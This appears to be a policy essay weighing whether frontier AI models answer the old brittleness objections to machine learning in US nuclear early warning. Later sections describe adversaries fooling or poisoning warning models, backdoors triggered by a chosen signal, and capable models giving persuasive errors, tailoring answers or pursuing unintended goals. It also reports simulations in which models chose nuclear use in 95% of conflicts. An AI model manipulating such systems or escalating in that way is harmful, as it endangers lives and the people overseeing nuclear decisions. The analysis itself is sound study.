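# Does Greater AI Capability Remove the Brittleness Objections to AI in Nuclear Warning?

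## How nuclear warning works and why machine learning was called brittle

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack and reporting it to national leaders while they still have time to act. In the United States, it is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the larger system that links sensors, commanders, leaders and nuclear forces. A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening, which is a false alarm, or by missing a real one.

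In the late 2010s, researchers began to ask whether machine learning belonged in this system. Machine learning software works out its own rules from examples, while older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The researchers worried most about brittleness, which means that a model does well under familiar conditions but fails abruptly when they change a little. Most of the models they knew did one task each. A general-purpose model of 2026 can read reports, interpret images and write an assessment, and the most capable ones, known as frontier models, do this far better than any model available to the early critics. Whether the old objections still apply depends largely on the part of the warning system in question.

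### From satellite to president

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how a warning would travel through the American system. The first sign of an attack would probably come from the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which detect the heat of a missile's rocket motor. The motor burns for only the first few minutes of flight. The missile then coasts through space, and large ground radars track it once it rises above their horizon. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England cover the short routes over the pole, while radars on Cape Cod and at Beale Air Force Base in California watch for missiles from submarines off the coasts. Coverage to the south is thinner because the United States closed its radars in Texas and Georgia. Hays considers this a weakness now that China has tested a weapon that could approach from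 that direction.

Software turns the raw signals into tracks, and operators judge whether a track might be a missile. If the indications pass certain thresholds, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon opens a series of secure conference calls. Officers first examine the warning data themselves. If the evidence of a launch strengthens, they move to a missile attack conference, where they confirm the details of the launch and coordinate a response. In a final conference they oversee the transmission of any order. The calls connect the centre with Strategic Command (which runs the nuclear forces), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defense and the president, and they follow a script to convey the essential facts quickly. Attack assessment, the judgment of whether a warning is a real attack and of what kind, happens mostly early in this sequence.

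The whole warning process has to fit inside the flight of the missile. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an attack from another continent and at "only minutes" for a missile from a submarine. All the stages share that time, so each minute an operator spends on a doubtful radar return leaves the president with a minute less. For a land-based missile, the officers may have time to hold one conference, recheck the data and hold another. For a submarine-launched missile, the stages probably overlap, and the president may hear of the attack while the operators are still arguing about the sensors.

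One long-standing safeguard against false alarms is dual phenomenology, the rule that a warning should be confirmed by two types of sensor that work by different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can dazzle an infrared sensor but does not affect radar. Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites and the radars each wrongly show a launch on one day in a thousand. If the two faults have unrelated causes, they will coincide on about one day in a million. If they share a cause, the second sensor adds much less and may add nothing. Confirmation also takes time, since radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. Hays thinks an indication from SBIRS alone might be enough to wake the president. He is less sure how officers should weigh lower-quality data from the large constellations of cheaper satellites that the Pentagon is now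 launching, which, unlike SBIRS, are not certified for nuclear use.

The importance of a warning depends on how a president might respond to it, and Hays distinguishes three options. Under launch on tactical warning, the United States would fire back once it had unambiguous confirmation of a large attack, before the missiles landed. Under what he calls launch under attack, it would wait for the first nuclear detonations on American or allied territory. (Many other writers use "launch under attack" for a launch before any detonation.) It could also ride out the attack and decide afterwards. American plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately leaves its choice unclear. A false alarm is most dangerous under launch on tactical warning, because the only evidence of an attack then comes from the sensors and the people who interpret them.

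Countries also differ over which error they fear more. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) draws on work by the China specialist Lora Saalman to argue that American officials worry first about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more that their systems would miss a disarming strike. A country that trusts its forces to survive a first strike loses less if it misses the start of one, so it has less reason to hand more of its warning to machines. Without that trust, it may accept more false alarms to avoid missing an attack. The same model would behave quite differently if tuned to suit one country rather than the other.

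### Four jobs for AI

Proposals to use AI in early warning cover at least four jobs. The most modest is cleaning sensor data, which means picking out missiles from clutter and rejecting objects that only resemble them. The next is fusion, which combines satellite, radar and other sources into one picture. Attack assessment goes further and judges whether a launch is a test, an accident or the start of a war, which a complete picture of the launch does not show. The most ambitious job is advising leaders on what to do.

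Nuclear early warning has been partly automated for decades. According to Horowitz and colleagues, early-warning systems rely heavily on automation to alert operators to possible incoming missiles, and the automation in nuclear operations has mostly consisted of if-then rules written by human experts. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the current American systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and operators interpreting the results. Some machine learning may already be in use. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo by a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists, says that early-warning sensors use simpler forms of AI but does not specify which forms.

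Narrow machine learning, meaning a model trained for one task on examples of that task, is most naturally used to clean sensor data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi mentions two further uses. One is comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. The other is spotting patterns in the readings that point to a faulty sensor, which would matter because technical failures have caused several past false alarms. An operator can check such a tool's output against the raw track, and the other sensors provide a further check on its mistakes.

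Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed for attack assessment, which means judging whether the launch is a threat. The nearest historical precedent is VRYAN, a computer program that the Soviet leadership had the KGB build during the Cold War. It compared American and Soviet strength and was supposed to tell the leaders when they would need to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues write that intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched what the leadership already believed, so the program's assessments repeated the leaders' fears with the added authority of a calculation. A better program would have received the same bad reports.

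In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) thought that an AI adviser with no connection to the launchers was a reasonable prospect by 2040 for at least some parts of decisions about escalation. The paper came out of three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held with nuclear and AI specialists in May and June 2017. Participants at one workshop disagreed considerably. Some wanted such decisions kept under strict human control, while others called that unrealistic.

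General-purpose models would be used mainly in assessment and advice, and in the part of fusion that involves written reports, since a classifier of infrared signatures cannot process a diplomatic cable. They may also enter indirectly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, worries about language models that analysts use outside NC3. An analyst might use one to summarise intelligence for a conventional purpose, and a colleague might include the summary in a wider assessment. That assessment might then reach people planning nuclear options, who would not know that a model had been used. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support such planning.

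Shanahan also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That was a generous reading even in 2025. In March of that year General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of closing the gap toward adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture. He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Some of the disagreement arises because "AI" can mean anything from a radar filter to a model that writes intelligence assessments.

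### What the Pentagon is asking for

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, was inviting bids for software to make sense of space and missile threats, called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places it in missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly which incoming objects to use scarce interceptors on. It is not a nuclear warning system, and DIU does not present it as one, but it is relevant to nuclear warning because it involves similar kinds of sensor and the same jobs of cleaning and fusing data, along with some assessment.

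DIU wants the software to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports, and to uncover patterns and predict "threat behaviors" beyond what human analysts could find alone. Results should reach the screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The outputs must have "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance" (a record of where each piece of data came from). Bidders must also document their models and training data so that the government can evaluate them, and DIU favours bidders that can generate or use synthetic data (artificial examples that stand in for real ones). The list of acceptable techniques runs from computer vision to knowledge graphs and does not single out large language models, though a general-purpose model would be an obvious candidate for handling both written reports and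 sensor feeds.

DIU leaves the degree of human involvement open. It asks for alerts that can support an analyst who approves each step, a human who only supervises, or "automated workflows", and it wants a direct feed to other machines as well as a display for operators. The time limit of a few seconds applies to processing, not to the time an operator would have to read the transparent reasoning before acting on it.

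Peck reports similar moves in industry. Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI company Camgian in July 2026 to bring AI into air and missile defence, and BAE has teamed up with Scale AI for a similar purpose. These are also missile-defence projects, and none of them is evidence that a frontier model is working inside the American nuclear warning chain.

### The four objections as their authors made them

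The earlier case against machine learning in nuclear warning, made largely in papers by Geist and Lohn and by Horowitz and colleagues, consists of four objections.

One objection is the lack of examples. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. They noted that a country preparing to strike first might look much like one preparing to retaliate because it expects to be struck. A model has no past cases from which to learn the difference. This objection concerns assessment, in this case the interpretation of an adversary's preparations. It applies less to cleaning sensor data, because missile tests and space launches supply real examples of what a rocket looks like to an infrared sensor, even if none of them was part of an attack.

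The second objection is that an adversary can fool the systems. At one of the RAND workshops, a group that included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce convincing fakes, held that vulnerability to manipulation is intrinsic to most machine learning. The group was discussing AI that searches for mobile missile launchers, and gave the example of a state exploiting this weakness to keep its launchers hidden. Such deception protects the hidden side's ability to retaliate, which is why Geist and Lohn thought it could be either stabilising or destabilising. A benefit is harder to see when the target is a warning system, because an attacker might hide a real launch or a third party might fake one. Horowitz and colleagues described two ways to fool a model. An adversary can craft an adversarial input, designed to cause an error, which the model may misidentify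 with high confidence. The adversary can also poison the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. In 2019 they knew of partial remedies for adversarial inputs but no solution.

Third, the systems fail on unfamiliar inputs. Horowitz and colleagues first made this point about older rule-based systems, which do well in predictable settings but often badly in novel ones because they can only follow the rules they have. They give the example of eight F-22 fighters that lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications in 2007, when crossing the international date line triggered a software fault. Critics expected machine learning to have a similar problem, caused by gaps in the training data instead of gaps in the rules.

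The last objection is that machine learning systems are opaque, so people cannot see why they do what they do. Horowitz and colleagues cited Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed everyone aboard. The crew had manual control but did not understand how the aircraft's automated systems would respond, and they took actions they would probably have avoided had they known. For warning systems, Horowitz and colleagues suggested that the screen show what the sensor measured, such as a flash, instead of a conclusion such as "launch", which the Soviet system announced in its 1983 false alarm. The operator would then have to interpret the measurement, which would take more time.

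The F-22 and Air France cases come from aviation, and neither involved machine learning. The critics had to argue by analogy because nobody had put a learned model in charge of judging whether a nuclear attack was under way. Their conclusion was accordingly measured. Horowitz and colleagues thought machine learning was too immature to work without human control in nuclear operations, but also that better automation in early warning might reduce false alarms.

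Geist and Lohn had already noticed that greater capability might weaken some objections more than others. They sorted the experts into camps, including Alarmists and Subversionists. Alarmists feared that governments would adopt AI before it was robust enough or before anyone understood its limits, a fear that should ease if the technology becomes robust and its limits become clear. Subversionists worried that an adversary would hack the system, poison its data or manipulate its inputs, and many experts at the workshops thought this could happen to "even a very capable AI". On that view, deception could remain about as serious a problem as capability increases.

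By 2025, critics had turned to the new models. In September, Shanahan judged that language models, including the frontier and reasoning models of the time, were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" to trust with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. Two of those three criticisms came from the older debate. The models have changed considerably since then.

### Promises of human control

Governments have responded to these worries mainly by promising that a human will decide. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that their approach to AI in nuclear weapons still centred on keeping a "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association, in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, counts such statements from seven nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It counts none from the other two, Israel and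 North Korea.

Commitments to human control over nuclear weapons differ in how much of the warning process they cover. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and the Trump administration repeated the American pledge in similar terms in May 2026. Taken literally, "informing" covers the sensors and the conferences. The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 is narrower, affirming human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, the US Congress set a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions, which concerns the steps after the president has decided. As of July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed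 definitions for any of these commitments and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put them into practice.

A president with sole authority over the weapons can still act on false information. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without directly controlling a weapon. The most telling evidence comes from the 2003 Iraq war, when Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, even though human operators had the final say over firing both times. Army investigators found that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, was pervasive among Patriot crews at the time and had contributed to the shootdowns. An officer assessing a nuclear warning would have far more people and procedures around them than a Patriot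 crew did, but might have no more time.

The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, has set out minimum conditions for human control to cover this kind of influence. Leaders must know when an AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Engineers can work on the first two conditions, and DIU wants reasoning, confidence scores and provenance from its bidders to that end. The time leaders have depends on where the missile was launched.

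## The case that more capable models remove the objections

The critics of 2018 and 2019 mostly had in mind software that learns one task from examples. An optimist can answer that frontier models differ enough from that software to escape the objections. Put as strongly as possible, the answer has six steps:

1. The objections describe classifiers trained for a single task, and developers do not build general-purpose models that way.
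2. A general-purpose model brings knowledge of physics, geography, military doctrine and politics to cases it has never met.
3. It can weigh many sources at once, so it can question what one sensor reports.
4. It can give reasons, which an officer can examine.
5. The alternative is tired officers and ageing software, and they fail too.
6. Capability has risen so fast that judgments based on older systems are out of date.

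If all six hold, a sufficiently capable model should make nuclear warning more reliable, in a crisis as well as on a quiet day.

Nobody seems to defend this argument as a whole. It combines claims from different people, some of whom reject each other's claims. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, want to automate far more of the nuclear system than most people in the debate do, but in their 2024 War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, they oppose using general AI for it. OpenAI staff make the broadest claims for general-purpose models in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), but they do not propose using such models in nuclear warning.

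### A modest claim and a strong one

Even cautious people tend to accept the modest claim that AI will improve the detection of launches and the fusion of data about them. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and later at the White House, said in ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast discussion *Nukes and AI* that it is "profoundly wrong" to ask for no AI in NC3. He expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" to early warning, but he wants the decision to use nuclear weapons to stay with the president. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), first published by War on the Rocks, thought that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving detection if the military implemented it properly. Higgins (2025), *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, published by an arms-control group, takes a similar view but warns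 of serious risks.

Strategic Command makes the same argument. Admiral Correll, its current head, wants to combine data from space-based sensors with intelligence. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, which would leave more time to warn leaders. He also said that AI would not replace humans in key decisions. His predecessor, General Cotton, called AI a source of "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*.

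The main benefit supporters expect is more time to decide. Michael Horowitz, one of the critics of 2019 and later a Pentagon official, sets out the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Faster missiles leave less time between launch and impact, and software that recognises a launch sooner could restore some of it. A leader with a few more minutes might deliberate instead of reacting, and would be under less pressure to respond to a false warning.

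The strong claim is that officers and leaders could rely on a model's assessment in a crisis, when they have little time to check it. Few people say this outright. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms-control official at the National Security Council, came close on ChinaTalk when he suggested that a frontier model inside NC3 could fuse intelligence and warning data much faster than people do and "maybe more accurately". The president would use the result in deciding whether to attack, wait or do something else.

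A better filter for infrared data would be enough to establish the modest claim, without a general-purpose model. The strong claim needs nearly all six steps and is mostly about the future, since nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, according to Scharre and Depp (2026) in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They found the department more interested in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and noted that it had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Shanahan worried that AI could enter nuclear assessment indirectly through such uses.

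### General knowledge in place of examples

A classifier of infrared signatures has no basis for judging a flash that fits none of the categories in its training data. A general-purpose model learns from a huge body of text, images and other material, and its user describes the task afterwards, so the lack of past nuclear attacks looks less damaging. No serving warning officer has seen a nuclear missile attack either. Officers rely on what they know about rockets, geography and the other side's habits, and a model with the same knowledge could, in principle, do the same.

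Pruet and colleagues give the best general support for this. They see more general systems taking over specialised functions. They also conclude from the years since 2016 that developers can put a great many problems that humans solve by thinking into a form deep learning can handle. Improvements in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive together, which suggests that the models gain something broader than skill at each task. Pruet and colleagues also report that AI now forecasts world events about as accurately as experts do. Of these abilities, forecasting is the closest to attack assessment, because both require judging situations that have never occurred in quite that form.

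Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, applies the idea to nuclear crises. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he describes nuclear strategy as anticipating an adversary in "extreme and largely unprecedented contingencies". He imagines a model that holds profiles of Chinese leaders and data on both sides' forces. If asked how China would respond to the United States destroying a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons, the model might estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these numbers as one input among several. Peters concludes that it is irresponsible not to use models if they can predict such responses better than humans.

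Peters writes about escalation, not warning, but an officer judging whether a launch is an attack also has to read an adversary in a situation without precedent. Peters's conclusion depends on a condition that nobody knows how to test. People learn to trust a forecaster by checking many forecasts against what happened. Checking whether events that a model rates at 2% happen about one time in fifty would take a few hundred events with that rating, and there have been no nuclear wars between nuclear-armed states. General knowledge can replace examples only if a model's skill on questions with known answers carries over to questions where its forecasts can't be checked.

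Pruet and colleagues write that deep learning will solve any challenge where success can be measured, given enough computing power and data, but they concede that progress so far has favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers. Engineers can score a launch detector against thousands of recorded signals, but they have no comparable way to score a judgment that a launch is the start of a war. Pruet and colleagues also list as an open question how well AI will draw conclusions from many sources under deception and tight time limits, which fairly describes attack assessment.

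Herbert Lin, a specialist in security and technology, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that general knowledge will not help much, because machine learning is basically statistics and a model can only reorganise what is already in its data. Humans, he says, can sometimes intuit what lies beyond current knowledge. A contributor to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, takes the opposite view and wants military research to assume that human intuition "has no inherent advantage over AI", though this is a starting point for research, not a finding. But Lin's argument is also weaker than it looks, because officers reorganise what they have learned too, and doing that well may be all that most warnings require. Tests on unfamiliar tasks, where models have recently improved rapidly, are needed to judge whether they do it well enough.

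Lowther and McGiffin avoid the issue by giving up on generality. Their War on the Rocks article proposes separate algorithms for narrow jobs, such as judging whether an infrared signature comes from an intercontinental missile. Several differently designed algorithms examine the same data, and a human steps in whenever they disagree. Each algorithm has flaws, but the designers hope the flaws will not coincide. Lowther and McGiffin would train the algorithms on the abundant data that the present system collects. Horowitz is more worried about training data, because developers would have to rely on simulated attacks, which raises the risk of a flaw in the algorithm. The two positions are compatible if the algorithm only has to recognise a rocket, but they conflict if it must also interpret what the launch means.

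### Questioning a sensor and giving reasons

The step about weighing many sources is probably the most persuasive. Suppose a satellite reports a launch from a site where the other country had announced a space launch for the same morning. A classifier given only the flash data cannot use the announcement, but a general-purpose model could read it, compare the trajectory with the announced one and check whether the radar data fit. It could do this in seconds, while officers might still be looking for the announcement. According to GovCIO Media & Research, Correll complained that intelligence data often stay inside individual agencies. A system that combines their data could therefore be useful even if it reasoned no better than the analysts. Lin also grants that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster.

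McGuire extends the point to deception. He said on ChinaTalk that people can use AI to check whether AI made something, and that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, will generally identify at least a large share of obviously false posts. This is weak evidence that AI could detect deception in nuclear warning. Grok catches falsehoods that other public sources contradict, and an adversary who set out to fool a warning system would try to avoid such contradictions.

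For the step to succeed, a model needs information independent of the source it is questioning. Lin's example is the false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Lin argues that an AI integrating those data would "almost certainly" have reported an attack, because recognising the error required looking outside the sensors. An optimist can accept this and conclude that the model should have more than sensor data. But the extra information would have to arrive within minutes, and each new source would give an adversary another place to plant false information. Vaddi said on ChinaTalk that people outside government already worry about deepfakes entering the decision process this way, though he thought scholars may have focused too much on the cyber danger,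 given how little AI the nuclear system yet uses.

None of these writers argues at length that a model could answer the old complaint about opacity by giving its reasons, though the Pentagon assumes as much when it requests software with "transparent reasoning". The argument would run roughly like this: Lin is right that nobody can find a conclusion by inspecting the billions of numbers inside a model, but the same is true of an officer's brain. Colleagues ask the officer for reasons and judge those. The War Room contributor quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who described intuition as fast problem-solving that the expert cannot describe in detail. By that definition, much human expertise is opaque too.

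A model's stated reasons can help an officer in two ways. They may point to a fact the officer can check, such as the announced space launch, which is useful even if the model reached its answer by some other route. They may also help the officer decide whether the model's judgment is sound, but only if they are the reasons that produced the answer, which has to be tested by experiment. An officer with two minutes would mostly rely on reasons in the second way, because there is often no time to check the facts.

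### Tired officers and ageing software

The case for comparing AI with the present system, and not with a perfect one, has several advocates. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that many parts of NC3 date from the Cold War, when missiles would have started from deep inside Soviet territory and left Washington time to react. Russian and Chinese modernisation is now shortening that time. In the later War on the Rocks article they added that a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, review the options and decide, possibly while moving to a bunker. The president does not take part in the regular exercises and so would do this without ever having practised. (Their remedy goes well beyond warning. In its automatic mode, the system would carry out a response that the president had chosen in advance.)

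Horowitz argues that tired, angry or undertrained people make deadly mistakes in war, and that algorithms might improve performance by reducing reliance on them. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, said he would now choose a Waymo driverless car over an average human driver every time, although the car will make some mistakes that a person would not. He expects that within five or ten years AI agents will gather and synthesise intelligence more thoroughly than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old". Vaddi replied that this was probably right, but that using nuclear weapons is a political decision that depends on a president's own assessment and experience. His reply leaves open whether AI should shape what the president is told.

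The comparison is fair in principle. If a new system produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer attacks than the old one, an occasional strange mistake is a poor reason to reject it. But passengers can trust a driverless car because it has made many ordinary trips, and its accidents can be compared with those of human drivers. A nuclear warning system watches for an event that has not happened, so its false alarms can be measured but its missed attacks cannot. The present system may also be better than its Cold War reputation. Vaddi said on ChinaTalk that decades of safety work have made the old kinds of false alarm and accident much harder to repeat, though not impossible. Optimists who cite the failures of 1979 are therefore comparing future AI with a system that has since changed.

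Unless a model replaces the officers, the relevant comparison is between officers with the model and officers without it. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those without the aid did better. People using the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully valid instruments contradicted it. So a model could be more accurate than the software it replaced and still make the whole system perform worse. People have also sometimes caught a machine's error, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that his computer's warning of an American attack was a malfunction.

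The comparison would favour AI only if officers working with a model outperformed today's officers and software in exercises realistic enough to show the difference. Militaries could run such trials for detection. For assessment, the exercise writers would have to guess what a real attack looks like, and the result would depend partly on those guesses.

### Old verdicts on new models

The last step of the argument is that evidence about models quickly goes out of date. When Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026, ChatGPT was little more than three years old. They describe a second way of improving models, which developers found in autumn 2024. Letting a model spend more computing time on reasoning before it answered brought an immediate jump in performance on many hard problems. A critic who tested a model before then would have missed abilities that this approach now produces.

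Horowitz argues that outdated distrust could itself be dangerous. He expects users to trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little after disappointments, even as it improves. He calls this second stage a trust gap. With experience, their expectations come to match the technology's real performance. He cites the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, and their army probably fought worse as a result. In nuclear warning, a military in the trust gap might ignore software that would have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz adds that faster progress could ease some safety concerns, because accidents would become less likely and operators might gain confidence sooner.

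This is the most careful support available for the optimists, but Horowitz acknowledges its limits. He is discussing algorithms built for specific tasks, not general AI, and he says there is no evidence yet to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability. He sees the greatest danger when enthusiasm is high enough for deployment but the reliability problems remain. He suggests that a little too much distrust could be a useful safeguard in detecting missile attacks. His third stage also depends on experience, and a warning crew would get very little experience of the cases that matter most, so it might never learn whether it trusted its model too much or too little.

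The same reasoning can excuse any bad result. Peters cites a study from King's College London in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. On ChinaTalk, McGuire said such findings reflect the current state of the technology and could change, and a reader commented that the study had used some of the cheaper models available. Both points are reasonable, but anyone relying on them still has to show that the particular failing shrinks as models improve. Some of the experts whom Geist and Lohn consulted expected an adversary to be able to fool even a very capable AI. If a new model makes its predecessor's failures irrelevant, the same applies to its successes, so a warning centre that upgraded its model every few months would never have a long record for the one it was using.

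## The case that the objections persist or change form

Even a warning centre that kept one model for twenty years would mostly record quiet days. Some critics conclude that the four objections come from the problem itself and have little to do with how good any particular model is. They hold this position, the persistence view, because there is no record of nuclear attacks to learn from, opponents adapt, and nobody can prove that a system would be reliable in a real attack.

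Other critics expect models to improve a great deal but worry that the problems will change form. They argue that a crude classifier fails in ways that engineers recognise, while a capable model may make persuasive errors, adapt its answers to its user, or pursue something its developers did not intend. Many writers hold some of both views, but the two lead to different advice about whether to wait for better models.

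### Limits that come with the problem

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Peter Singer, who writes about war and technology (he is not the philosopher), briefly argues that the objections persist. Before trusting an AI with nuclear decisions, he says, a government would need it to be more capable than humans and extremely hard for an opponent to manipulate. Capabilities have improved greatly, but adversarial robustness "has historically proven very challenging". He adds that there is no training data for fighting nuclear wars. Singer is discussing whether AI could decide on a launch, which he thinks no government will allow. His point about manipulation applies fully to warning, since an attacker gains as much by fooling the sensors' software as by fooling an adviser, but his point about data applies mainly to attack assessment.

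Singer also claims more broadly that hallucination (confident output with no basis in fact) and bias will remain in military AI "no matter how far the technology advances". One reason he gives is that training data can never fully represent the real world. He argues that more military data would not solve this, because no two wars are the same and records of counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to today's wars. But incomplete data isn't enough to support his prediction, since an officer's experience doesn't fully represent the world either. The prediction depends on how much accuracy a model loses when a case differs from its training data. If that loss kept shrinking, the data would still be incomplete, but this would matter less and less.

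Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the London institute Chatham House, gives a better reason to expect the loss to remain large. She points to the difference between peacetime and crisis data. Nuclear crises are rare, and each depends on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved, so a model that learned from other kinds of crisis is more likely to miss or misread the signals. Suppose a country regularly disperses its bombers for exercises. A model would learn that dispersal is routine, and a better model would learn this more precisely. In a crisis, the same movement might mean that the country is about to strike or fears being struck. A general-purpose model may have read about past nuclear crises, but there have been few of them.

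Messmer is also concerned that AI decisions are hard to explain. Rule-based software applies the same rules each time, so people can reproduce its decisions. Neural networks find patterns in ways humans do not, which makes their decisions hard to understand and sometimes impossible to repeat. She fears that officers would have neither the time nor the information to challenge a false alarm. Her objection about repeatability is weaker than her objection about understanding, because engineers can usually get a fixed network to give the same answer to the same input. But they can't tell beforehand which inputs will produce a bad answer. Messmer still thinks AI in early warning could reduce risk by giving leaders more time.

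Vladislav Chernavskikh, a researcher at SIPRI, says the challenges of bringing advanced AI into the nuclear domain include unreliable output, vulnerability to cyberattack, a lack of good data, inadequate hardware and weak national industry. A determined government could fix the last two with enough money. The argument that the objections persist concerns the first three.

Another difficulty is that opponents respond to improvements. Singer reports that recent Chinese wargames have focused on how to "break intelligence", preparing for battles in which each side's AI tries to distort what the other's perceives. In a 2024 article, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) ask whether the United States should extend dual phenomenology to software, so that two AI systems with different algorithms and training data would have to agree. This remedy fits the view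 that the objections persist, because it assumes that either system may fail. But an opponent who learns of it will look for a way to fool both systems.

Depp and Scharre also argue that AI often lacks the contextual understanding that Petrov used in 1983, when he noticed that the reported attack was suspiciously small and that ground radars had not detected it. They say "often," so better models might have that understanding, but better models are less likely to resolve their objection about human attention. They consider it unrealistic to expect a person to watch a machine passively for hours, then suddenly spot a fault and take over, and a more reliable model would give that person even less to do.

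The claim about proof rests on the old computing rule "garbage in, garbage out". Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, adds that people can recognise bad output only if they can test it against the truth. For missed attacks, no such test exists until a real attack. Lin also lists features that make a nuclear use of AI less risky: minimal stakes, commercial demand for the same thing, time for human review, clear criteria for evaluation, and ways to isolate a failure and limit its effects. Attack assessment has almost none of these. A better model might save some time for review, but it would not lower the stakes or provide a way to score the answers.

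### Harder failures from better models

Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, explains that the type of failure changes with the type of software. Models based on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, generalise far better than the rule-based AI that nuclear systems have used since the Cold War. But Saltini argues that they have four limitations of their own: unreliability, opacity, vulnerability to cyberattack and misalignment with human values.

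She uses "unreliability" to mean hallucination. A chatbot may make up facts about a historical event, and a vision model may detect an object that is not there, which in a warning system could be a missile. When the F-22s crossed the date line in 2007, the failure was obvious because the pilots lost their navigation. A false statement made as confidently as a true one gives no such sign.

The contrast between visible old failures and hidden new ones is partly overdrawn, since the Soviet system of 1983 also reported an attack with apparent certainty, and it had no deep learning. A writer for the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, claims that the systems now entering service in all nine nuclear-armed states are more confident and more opaque than Petrov's console. Lin gives reason to doubt this, noting that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for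 any particular task in nuclear command and control. A more defensible claim is that a general-purpose model can give a plausible argument for a mistaken alarm, which Petrov's console could not do.

Saltini predicts that AI models will become more opaque. She argues that models become less transparent as they grow more complex and perform better, and that designers who want transparency have to give up some performance. This may be too strong as a general law, because researchers can study a finished model without changing it, though they still understand only parts of what they find. A risk-assessment memo from the Federation of American Scientists makes the narrower, more plausible prediction that more complex models will be harder to debug and that opacity can allow tampering to spread unnoticed. For instance, poisoned training data might leave a backdoor that makes the model misbehave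 on a chosen signal.

Opaque recommendations from a decision-support system can also bias a decision-maker towards acting, according to SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. This bias would be most dangerous under launch on tactical warning.

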